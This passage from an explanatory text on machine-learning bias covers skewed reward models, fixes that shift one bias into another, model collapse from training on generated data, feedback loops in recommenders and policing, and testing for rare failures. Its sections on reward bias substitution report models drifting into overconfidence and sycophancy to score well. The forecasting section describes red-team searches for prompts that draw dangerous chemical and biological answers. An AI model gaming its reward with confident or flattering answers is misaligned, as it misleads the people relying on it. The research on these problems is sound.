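| Label at the start | HPS | ImageReward | CLIP | PickScore | Fine-detail baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian (147 pictures) | 93.2% | 83.7% | 40.1% | 30.6% | 15.0% |
| Black (461) | 86.1% | 80.5% | 32.8% | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| Latino (78) | 88.5% | 64.1% | 35.9% | 24.4% | 33.3% |
| White (1,114) | 99.1% | 96.7% | 86.6% | 78.4% | 90.3% |

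Averaged over the three non-White groups, the baseline moved about 20% of pictures to White, so the optimisation procedure causes some drift on its own. HPS moved 89% and ImageReward 76%, while PickScore, at 21%, was no worse than the baseline on this measure. When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the scores instead of raising them, the figures for HPS and ImageReward fell to about 25% and 30%, which is good evidence that these two reward models pushed the pictures towards White.

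In a further test, reward models scored sets of nearly matched pictures that differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White faces highest even for prompts with words such as "dishonest", so they were not simply linking White faces with praise. For occupations, the score differences between pictures of men and women tended to follow the gender make-up of the United States workforce.

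When prompts specified gender, raising the PickScore increased the share of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The classifier uses CLIP, which is also one of the reward models tested and the starting point for two others, so some of the changes may show up more in the classifier's labels than in what a person would notice. The study adjusted one picture at a time, and training a generator's parameters on the same rewards could have a smaller or larger effect. The design also does not separate the raters' own preferences from skews in the pictures they rated or in the underlying models.

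### Separate rewards for different people

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward for each group instead of a single score for everyone, then trains one policy to maximise the expected reward of whichever group is worst off. Xiao and colleagues cite it among the early work on this problem. The table applies the method, with invented rewards, to the earlier example of nine raters who like short answers and a tenth who needs the steps.

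| Answer | Reward for the nine | Reward for the tenth | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Steps only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Short, with steps below | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the combined answer replaces the short one, nine people lose 0.2 each and the tenth gains 0.8. The total falls, so the average is higher with the short answer, but MaxMin selects the combined one.

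Comparing the two groups' rewards only makes sense if a reward of 0.8 means the same for both, and raters' choices between answers cannot establish that. Adding 1 to all of the tenth rater's scores would leave every Bradley–Terry prediction unchanged, but the tenth rater would then never appear worse off than the others, and MaxMin would pick the short answer. Developers therefore have to choose a common scale and a common zero point, such as each group's average reward under the starting policy, and these choices partly determine who counts as worst off.

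Group-robust preference optimisation applies group DRO directly to people's comparisons, so it avoids comparing rewards. It gives more weight to the group whose choices the policy currently predicts worst. A group can be hard to predict because training has neglected it, or because its members disagree or choose carelessly. The extra weight achieves little when the cause is disagreement or carelessness, just as it did with photographs too dark to judge.

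If the system has information about what each user wants, it can give the nine a short answer and the tenth the steps, instead of a compromise, and every answer gets a reward of 1. This is like fitting the robot with an ice sensor. It requires enough comparisons from each group to learn a separate reward, and a way to determine which reward applies, such as asking the user. Separate rewards suit differences in taste better than differences about facts, because a reward learned only from people who share a misconception would probably give higher scores to answers that endorse it.

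### When fixing one bias feeds another

Developers can also correct a reward model for a specific fault, such as favouring long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

A correction can move the problem instead of solving it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They ran each penalty strength with four random seeds.

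| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made the answers shorter, as intended. It also made the model more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions, and the model's confidence became less reliable as a predictor of whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have concluded that the penalty had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, which shows that the penalty caused the changes.

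Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models already tend to favour confident answers, so overconfidence becomes an easier way to score well. The experiment supports this explanation for overconfidence, but the loss of accuracy could have a simpler cause, since shorter answers leave less room to work through a question.

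Such a shift requires the two traits to be linked, and the links can be unexpected. Among 14,375 answers to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although it had no clear effect on sycophancy in the Llama experiment.

The usual test of a corrected reward model is its accuracy on a fixed set of answers, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can detect substitution reliably. They construct four cases that have the same reward, correction and test data, and differ only in the starting policy. The correction works cleanly in the first case and has a side effect in the second. In the third it shifts the bias to a different trait, and in the fourth it removes something useful. The test results are identical in all four, even if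 the tester knows the true reward of every answer.

The differences appear only in the optimised model's output. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve had improved the quality of the optimised model's answers but had not been fully checked for side effects. Even the recommended test covers only the traits on its list, so it will miss a bias that has moved to an unmeasured trait.

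## When a model's outputs shape its next training data

Developers retrain most deployed models periodically, and by then people's use of the old model may have changed the data available for the new one. This feedback loop spans training rounds, unlike the loop described earlier, in which common answers become more common within a single round of reinforcement learning.

A model can produce some of the data used to train its successor, as when people post photographs it has tagged and a developer later collects them. It can also limit what data is available, since a shop learns little about demand for a product that its recommendation model never shows. If a model serves some users so badly that they leave, the next dataset will contain fewer people like them.

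### Labels written by the previous model

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) study data feedback, in which a model produces part of its successor's training data. In their example, two thirds of the women pictured in a healthcare dataset are nurses and one third are doctors. Nothing in the pictures distinguishes them, so the most accurate model labels every new picture "nurse". If four fifths of new labels come from the model and the rest from people, the share of pictures labelled "nurse" in the training data climbs towards 0.2 × 67% + 0.8 × 100% = 93%.

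A model that labelled a random two thirds of the pictures "nurse" would keep the share at 67%, because its labels would have the same mix as the data. But it would be less accurate, as was the recommender that picked genres at random in 70/30 proportions.

Real models fall between these extremes. Suppose each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the model, and the model's skew exceeds that of its training data by at most $\delta$. If the training data have drifted from the original mix by $d$, the model's labels are off by at most $d + \delta$, while people's labels are not off at all. The drift stops growing when

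$$d = \frac{k}{m+k}\,(d+\delta),$$

which gives $d = k\delta/m$. The model's own skew is then off by

$$d + \delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

Taori and Hashimoto prove that this is an upper limit in every round, as long as $\delta$ does not grow with the dataset. If $\delta$ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points when the model produces half of the new labels and 10 points when it produces 80%.

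They then simulated the loop. In one dataset, half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. The network always picked the most likely label, as does the model that calls everyone a nurse. But networks that fit all their training examples often reproduce the data's proportions among inputs they can't tell apart. Accuracy also rose by 1.6 points, because the training set kept growing.

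The loop was much less stable on the photographs of activities from *Men Also Like Shopping*. In activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. Sixteen rounds later, that share had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. In activities skewed towards men, the model labelled a growing share of people as men.

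For text, the method of generation mattered most. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, a small language model, complete sentences, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetition. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Overfitting the model made beam search behave more like sampling and lowered its final average to 0.8, but it also made the model much worse at predicting new text, raising its perplexity from 32 to 599.

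These are simulations, but developers have faced the problem in practice. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried about training their translation model on its own output.

### How rare cases disappear

A model can match the data's proportions on average and still lose a rare case by chance. Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 delivery runs, one of them icy, and replaces them with 1,000 runs generated by a model that has learned the proportions perfectly. The chance that none of the new runs is icy is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. The next model would then have no example of ice, and further rounds of copying couldn't bring it back. After ten rounds, the chance that ice has disappeared is about 84%. The expected share of icy runs is still 1 in 1,000, because ice becomes more common in the few cases where it survives.

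Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this kind of degradation model collapse. It begins with the loss of improbable events, which form the tails of a distribution. They show that a simple distribution over separate outcomes must eventually shrink to a single outcome if each round uses a fixed number of samples and no new data is added.

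Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on text generated by its predecessor. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, along with some errors it would never have made. Performance on real text got worse, but only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original data. They generated the text with beam search, which probably narrowed its range further.

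### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

In the most severe experiments, the model's output from each round replaces all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that developers normally keep their old data and add to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose from round to round when generated text replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to that data.

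Their analysis of linear regression explains the difference. Each round of retraining adds noise. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount. If data accumulate, the labels from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the dataset, so the squared error they add shrinks as $1/i^2$, and the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the first round's error. The table also includes a dataset that grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output.

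| Rounds | Replace the data | Larger dataset, all from the latest model | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Rare features can disappear even when average error stays within a limit. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image generators on celebrity faces and kept all the data, later generators still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

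Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same figure showed collapse had been avoided, because the error stayed bounded. Schaeffer, who worked on both replies, expects no catastrophic rise in average loss if real and generated data accumulate together. But *Position* also predicts that some real tail data will be lost, at an unknown rate.

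Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss of rare words directly. The main experiment trained a simple model, which predicts each word from the previous two, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then on its own output for 12 rounds. Rare words were those outside the 1,000 most frequent.

| Training text in each round | Rare words still present | Rare words in the fresh text alone | Perplexity, relative to the start |
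|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output only | 20% | – | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 15% | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 40% | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 60% | 1.3 |
| All past text kept | 100% | – | 1.3 |

The word counts in the first four rows almost exactly match what chance losses from sampling would produce, so nothing else is needed to explain them for this model. The last row is 100% by construction, because it counts words in the training text, which always includes the original book. It doesn't show that the model still uses those words.

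Le also repeated the OPT-125m experiment with ordinary sampling instead of beam search. After ten rounds of training on its own output, the model retained 59% of rare words. Selecting data for quality can eliminate far more of them. When each round kept only the half of the samples to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5% of rare words survived, compared with 57% when it kept a random half. In the Darwin experiment, a filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them, but perplexity rose faster because the filter also preserved the errors around them.

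Information can also go out of date. Le invented 2,000 people and gave each a 40% chance of moving to a different city in each round. When 30% of the text was fresh, models that started from their predecessors' parameters gave an outdated city for 21% of people. A developer who preserves rare facts therefore has to check which are still true.

Theorists still disagree about how much human data is enough. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derive a ratio of human to generated data that guarantees stability. The ratio rises steeply as the rarest outcome gets rarer. For an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000, at the normal sampling temperature, their formula requires more than two million human examples for each generated one. This is a sufficient condition, so a much lower ratio may work. In Le's experiments, 10% fresh text stopped the decline, but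 only after some had occurred.

Other results from 2025 and 2026 depend on the setting. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes findings on mixed data that range from significant harm to no collapse. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), image-style generators stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if the data come from a stable source.

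Accumulation can also fail before the final model is trained. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a preliminary step that selects which variables, such as genes, the model may use. If generated labels make a relevant variable look unimportant, this step discards it, and no later training on the remaining variables can recover the information. Keeping old data prevents this only if the relevant variables still rank high enough to be selected when the old and generated labels are pooled.

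Keeping the original data is therefore a good defence against runaway average error, but the evidence that it preserves rare content is weaker. Nobody has measured how quickly the largest language models lose rare content. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that communities with little text online would be hit hardest, since generated text can more easily swamp a small body of real text. They add that filters meant to remove generated text may also discard authentic but unusual language. Their argument from the mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't measure harm to those communities.

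### Items that nobody saw

A recommender learns mainly from what people do with the items it shows them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) warn in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* that a missing click does not mean dislike, because the user may never have seen the item. Popularity bias arises when popular items get more exposure, which brings them more clicks and then still more exposure.

Suppose two films each have a 10% chance of being clicked when shown. In the first 100 showings of each, film A happens to get 12 clicks and film B gets 8. The recommender then shows only A. After 1,000 more showings, A has about 112 clicks to B's 8, so it looks about 14 times as popular.

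Logging what the system did and did not show corrects most of this error. A's estimated click rate is then 112/1,100, or 10.2%, and B's is 8%. But B still ranks second, so the recommender never shows it again and collects no new data to correct the 8% estimate, which is too low.

Random exploration fixes this by giving B some showings regardless of its rank. If the recommender picks at random between the films 10% of the time, B gets 5% of showings. Over the next 5,000 showings, B is shown 250 times and gets about 25 clicks, which raises its estimated rate to 9.4%. The developer can also divide each film's clicks by its probability of being shown. In 1,000 showings, A gets about 95 clicks and B gets about 5, and 95/0.95 and 5/0.05 both equal 100. An estimate from five clicks is rough, and the method would not work if B had no chance of being shown.

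Exploration reduces engagement when the random items are worse than those they replace. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) simulated 100 users whose opinions shifted towards whatever they saw. More random content made opinions less extreme but reduced engagement. Much of that reduction was built into the simulation, which assumed that people engage more with content they agree with. They suggest guaranteeing each kind of content a minimum exposure and choosing the most relevant items while meeting that minimum.

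Chen and colleagues describe a survey that gives direct evidence of skewed data from real users. It asked people to rate randomly chosen items and compared the results with ratings of items they had chosen themselves. People tended to choose items they liked, so ordinary ratings were a biased sample. The survey supports the claim that users' choices skew the data, but it did not follow a recommender through repeated retraining, so it does not show how much the feedback loop amplifies popularity.

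### Patrols and recorded crime

The same problem arises when software sends police to where it predicts crime and then learns from the crimes they find there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) proves in a mathematical model that such software can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

An urn of coloured balls can model this feedback. It starts with one red ball for neighbourhood A and one blue ball for neighbourhood B. In each round, 20 patrols split between the neighbourhoods in the same proportions as the balls. A patrol finds a crime 60% of the time in A and 40% in B, and each crime found adds a ball of that neighbourhood's colour. If patrols split in proportion to the crime rates instead, A would get 60% of the patrols. The table uses average numbers of crimes, so some figures are fractions.

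| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | A's share of balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 58% |
| 2 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 7 | 3.3 | 63% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 66% |
| 4 | 13.1 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 68% |

A's share rises past 60% in the second round and past 90% by round 300. A's higher crime rate affects the urn twice, because each patrol there records more crime and A also gets more patrols. If the crime rates were equal, the expected share would stay wherever it started, so adding records would never correct an initial imbalance.

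Ensign and Friedler show that changing the software's inputs can stop the loop and let it learn the true rates. In the urn, one such change divides the crimes found in each neighbourhood by its share of patrols. In round 2, this gives 7/0.583 = 12 for A and 3.3/0.417 = 8 for B, the correct 60/40 split. This is the same correction as for the two films, and it also requires some patrols in both neighbourhoods.

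Residents' crime reports also help, because they don't depend on where the police are. If residents reported six crimes in A and four in B every round, A's share would settle at about 69% instead of rising towards 100%. Ensign and Friedler likewise found that reports weaken the loop but can't remove it by themselves. Their proof explains how a loop can arise but doesn't measure how much real police software has distorted patrols.

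### When badly served users leave

If a group of users gets poor results and leaves, it counts for less in the average loss that the next model is trained to minimise, and that model serves the group even worse. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues analysed this loop in 2018 as repeated loss minimisation.

Suppose a dictation app has one setting, which ranges from 0, which suits the majority's accent perfectly, to 1, which suits the minority's. A user's loss is the squared distance between the app's setting and their ideal one, and it equals the share of their group who leave after each round. The app starts with 600 majority users and 400 minority users, and each round it gains 150 new majority users and 100 new minority users. Minimising the average loss sets the app to the minority's current share of users, which is 0.4 in the first round.

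| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 654 | 356 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 723 | 307 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 809 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 912 | 208 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

By round 5, the average loss has fallen by more than a third and the app has more users than it started with. A developer who tracked only those two figures would think the app was improving, although the minority's loss has nearly doubled. The average improves partly because it no longer includes the people who left.

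DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss, gives a setting of 0.5. Both groups then have a loss of 0.25 and lose a quarter of their users per round. Newcomers exactly replace them, so the app keeps 600 majority users and 400 minority users. The developer could get the same setting without group labels by minimising CVaR over the worst 40% of users. However, the majority's loss is 0.25 in every round, whereas minimising the average loss would start it at 0.16 and then reduce it. The app also has 1,000 users in round 5 instead of 1,120, so a company that cares only about total users would prefer to minimise the average loss.

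Another correction is to keep weighting the groups 60/40, as in the original data, however many users remain in each. The setting then stays at 0.4 and the minority's loss stays at 0.36. The minority still shrinks, but it levels off at about 278 users.

A platform's user population can also become skewed without retraining if one group leaves at a higher rate than another. In a simulation by De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform had 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round, it had suitable content for 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, and everyone else left. New users resembled those who remained, so the second group came to dominate.

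People who stay may also change their behaviour in response to a model. Microsoft Research describes an economic model in which a university admits applicants by test score. Qualified students in one group score above 1,200, and those in another score above 1,500. A threshold of 1,400 gives the first group less reason to invest in education, so fewer of its members become qualified. The university then raises the threshold to 1,500, which discourages them further. Subsidising the cost of education raises the first group's qualification rate, but separate admission rules could help or harm the group. The evidence comes from theory and partly simulated data.

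### Collecting rare cases on purpose

Operators of deployed machines can look for rare cases instead of relying on a random sample. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes a million runs a month, 1,000 of them icy, and the company can store 10,000 recordings. A random sample would contain about ten icy runs. If the robots instead save a recording whenever their wheels slip, which happens on 80% of icy runs and 0.5% of others, the company gets 800 icy runs among 5,795 recordings.

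Ice makes up 14% of these recordings but only 0.1% of real runs, so a developer who wants the true average has to give the icy ones less weight, as in importance sampling. The trigger also misses the 200 icy runs without a slip and may miss other dangers completely. The company can use its remaining storage for a random sample, which shows how common each condition is and may reveal problems that no trigger was designed to catch.

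Avoiding risky ramps can also limit the data the robots record. If they avoid every ramp the current model classifies as icy, the company will never find out which of those ramps were safe, and the next model will probably avoid them too. Sending robots down those ramps at random would provide the missing data, but it is a bad idea when people are nearby. The company could test the ramps at a crawl with a person supervising, or close a few of them to the public first.

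## Measuring performance on conditions that seldom occur

Most test sets are a random sample of the available data, so a condition is as rare in the test as it is in use. If one delivery run in 1,000 is icy, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of including no icy runs, and a robot that falls on every icy ramp can then get a perfect score.

### The rule of three

Suppose the robot completes $n$ test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

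$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes $n$ independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its overall failure rate is approximately $3/n$ for large $n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from rounding $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.1%.

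Only about three of those runs will be icy. With $n = 3$ the approximation is useless, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the rate of falls on ice, so the test can't rule out a robot that falls on six in ten icy ramps. There is also a 5% chance that the test includes no icy runs, in which case it gives no bound for ice.

The company needs about 300 icy runs without a fall to bring the bound on ice down to 1%, which means about 300,000 runs if it samples at random. One fall in those icy runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

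These figures are valid only if the runs are independent and resemble those in actual use. Three hundred trips down the same frozen ramp on one morning reveal little about other ramps. A software update also weakens the evidence from earlier runs, because the new version may behave differently.

### Reporting by group

The simplest improvement is to report accuracy separately for each group. *AI Failed to Detect Jaw Tumors in Radiographs* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *BMC Oral Health* that shows how an overall figure can hide differences between groups. The researchers trained two networks on jaw X-rays, using diagnoses confirmed by tissue samples. The first sorted the images into abscesses, cysts and tumours, with an accuracy of 96.4% on the training set and 71.1% on 90 test cases. The second marked where the lesion was and named its type. The table shows the counts implied by the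 published percentages.

| Lesion | Test cases | First network correct | Second network located it | Second network named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abscess | 40 | 35 | 26 | 20 |
| Cyst | 40 | 29 | 15 | 13 |
| Tumour | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Averaging the first network's accuracy over the three types gives 53.3%, which is a better warning than 71.1%. Only the first network missed every tumour, although Yesil writes that the system did. The second located six of the ten tumours and named three correctly.

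Ten tumours are also too few for a precise estimate. By the same formula, a network that recognises up to 26% of tumours could plausibly score zero out of ten. Even 26% would be far too low for a tool meant to help dentists decide which patients need urgent care.

Reporting by group fails if nobody has labelled the relevant group, or if a group mixes easy and hard cases. A robot may cope with rough frost and fall on clear ice, and a single figure for "icy" would hide this. Very small groups can also show high failure rates by chance. If a robot's true failure rate is 10% in every condition, and the company tests 100 conditions with 20 runs each, about four conditions will show a failure rate of 25% or more. A bad result in a small group therefore needs a second test on new data.

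### Finding weak slices automatically

A slice is a set of test cases that have something in common, and slice discovery looks for slices that nobody has labelled. A typical method clusters pictures by the features that a network computes from them, then ranks the clusters by error rate.

Suppose the robot's camera network mislabels 2% of 10,000 test photographs, but in one cluster of 50 it mislabels 20. Someone looks through the cluster and notices wet leaves on most of the ramps. The company then photographs more ramps with wet leaves to check whether the network often mislabels them too, because a search through hundreds of clusters will turn up some with high error rates by chance.

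The method assumes that the failures lie close together in feature space. If the network has never learned to detect leaves, leafy and clean ramps may have nearly the same features, and the errors will scatter across many clusters. Features from a different network may separate leafy ramps from clean ones.

Slice discovery also can't find a weakness on cases missing from the test set. Gesund.at's *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (2026) reports on a study that found considerable gaps in collections of skin images. Some tools therefore examine the data instead of a model's errors. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that looks for misleading correlations a medical model might learn.

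### Testing in simulation

Developers can use a simulator to make ice more common in tests, as they can in training. If half of 3,000 simulated ramps are icy and the robot never falls, the upper bound on its failure rate on ice drops from 63% to 0.2%. The bound for ordinary ramps rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, because only half the runs now test them. Developers can then use importance sampling to estimate the overall failure rate.

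The assumption most likely to fail is that simulated ice behaves like real ice. If the simulated ice has too much grip, more simulated runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. A modest number of real runs on ice can show whether the robot slides as far as the simulator predicts.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of sampling them. To test a robot, a second program controls disturbances such as gusts and sensor errors. It earns a reward for making the robot fail, and the reward is larger if the disturbances were likely. Suppose the robot falls after one violent gust, with probability 1 in 10,000, or after two small, independent sensor errors in a row, each with probability 1 in 50. The two errors together have probability 1 in 2,500, so the search earns a larger reward for them. The developer learns the most likely way to fail that the search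 has found, which is often more useful for repairs than a failure rate.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it may have left out the dangerous disturbance or stopped too soon. A search can also find failures that are too unlikely to matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) raises both problems with searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave.

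### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

A test of a language model usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no dangerous answers, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3%, or about 300 dangerous answers in the next 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues propose using the results of small tests to forecast how often such answers will occur in deployment.

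A developer can get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 almost never produces the behaviour in a single try, but the developer can measure that probability by sampling many answers or, for a particular answer, calculate it from the model's own probabilities.

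Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, Jones and colleagues assume that

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where they estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test. The table applies the formula to invented measurements from a test of 1,000 queries. Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the last column by 0.75.

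| Riskiest one query in | Source | Elicitation probability | $-\log_{10} Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | measured | 1 in 100 million | 8 |
| 1,000 | measured | 1 in a million | 6 |
| 10,000 | forecast | 1 in 32,000 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | forecast | 1 in 2,400 | 3.4 |

Small risks also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

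Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

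To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the trend continues beyond the data. Attackers who adapt to the model break the first assumption. The second can fail if one query in a million is of a completely different kind, because the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary queries provide no evidence of it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six.

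### Requiring every answer to be right

A model can also fail occasionally on inputs it usually handles well, and its accuracy on a single try is a poor guide to how often such failures will disrupt a long task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

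The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Among 12 representative models, this stricter score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, although all of them scored at least 98.5% when repeated tries could make up for a failure. (The looser score is a form of pass@k.)

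Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently, gets four in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row right 61% of the time. The fall from about 97% to 86% therefore shows what a 3% error rate means for someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, and isn't evidence of an additional weakness.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five slightly older models had got it wrong in four tries. The exam therefore over-represents known weak points, and its scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, which suggests that better perception would reduce these errors more than longer reasoning would.

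### Testing whether optimisation caused the gap

These measurements don't show why a model does badly on a rare condition. Yesil blames the data for the missed tumours because two different networks both struggled. But both learned from the same X-rays, and changing only the network cannot show whether the problem was too few tumours or a training objective that gave them too little weight. Tumours may also be harder to recognise. *Artificial intelligence for the detection and diagnosis of oral and maxillofacial lesions* (2026), a review, explains that they are less common than jaw cysts and can look like them on X-rays.

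One way to test for an effect of training is to compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved before, during and after training. If a language model's correct answers to the same prompts, sampled with the same settings, become less varied during reinforcement learning, something in that stage caused the change, such as the objective, the optimiser or the new training data. Computing a measure such as PCMD or bias amplification at each checkpoint can show how the skew changes.

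To isolate the effect of the objective, the developer can keep the data fixed and change only what training minimises, as Sagawa and colleagues did with the bird photographs. The developer needs to put the same effort into choosing settings for each version, and to train each with several random seeds to show how much results vary by chance. The comparison also includes the baseline described earlier, a model trained on the rare group alone.

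Suppose a network predicts the robot's stopping distance on a ramp. The table gives four invented sets of results, each showing the share of icy ramps on which the prediction was close enough to be useful.

| Trained on ice only | All ramps, average loss | All ramps, worst-group loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Too little data on ice, or inputs that lack the necessary information |
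| 50% | 70% | 71% | Other ramps help, and the average objective costs almost nothing |
| 70% | 50% | 69% | The average objective lowers accuracy on ice |
| 70% | 50% | 51% | Joint training does harm that extra weight does not repair |

The last pattern could occur in a large network that fits all its training data, since loss weights then have little lasting effect. The ice-only model can also be misleading as the only baseline. With very few training examples it will perform poorly, so a joint model may beat it easily and still do much worse than a model trained with another objective.

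These measurements require enough rare test cases. If each model is tested on 46 separate icy ramps, a gap between 70% and 50% is only about twice its standard error. Testing both models on the same ramps usually reduces the number needed, but three ramps are always too few.

### Conditions nobody has listed

Group reports, simulators and lists of disturbances mostly cover dangers that someone has thought of. The records of past runs can at least give an idea of how much is missing. If staff sort $n$ runs by condition and find $f_1$ conditions that occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run involves a new condition is

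$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The chance that the next run will meet a condition not yet seen can be estimated by dividing the number of conditions seen exactly once by the total number of runs (the Good-Turing estimate). If 12 conditions were each seen once in 3,000 runs, the estimate is 0.4%, or about one run in 250. Conditions seen only once suggest that there are many others that were just as likely to appear but didn't.

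The estimate depends on how finely people divide the conditions and whether they notice the differences at all. If nobody records ice, a run on an icy ramp counts as another run on a dry one. The estimate also doesn't show whether new conditions are dangerous, since a ramp with a new coat of paint and a ramp with a missing plank each count as one new condition.

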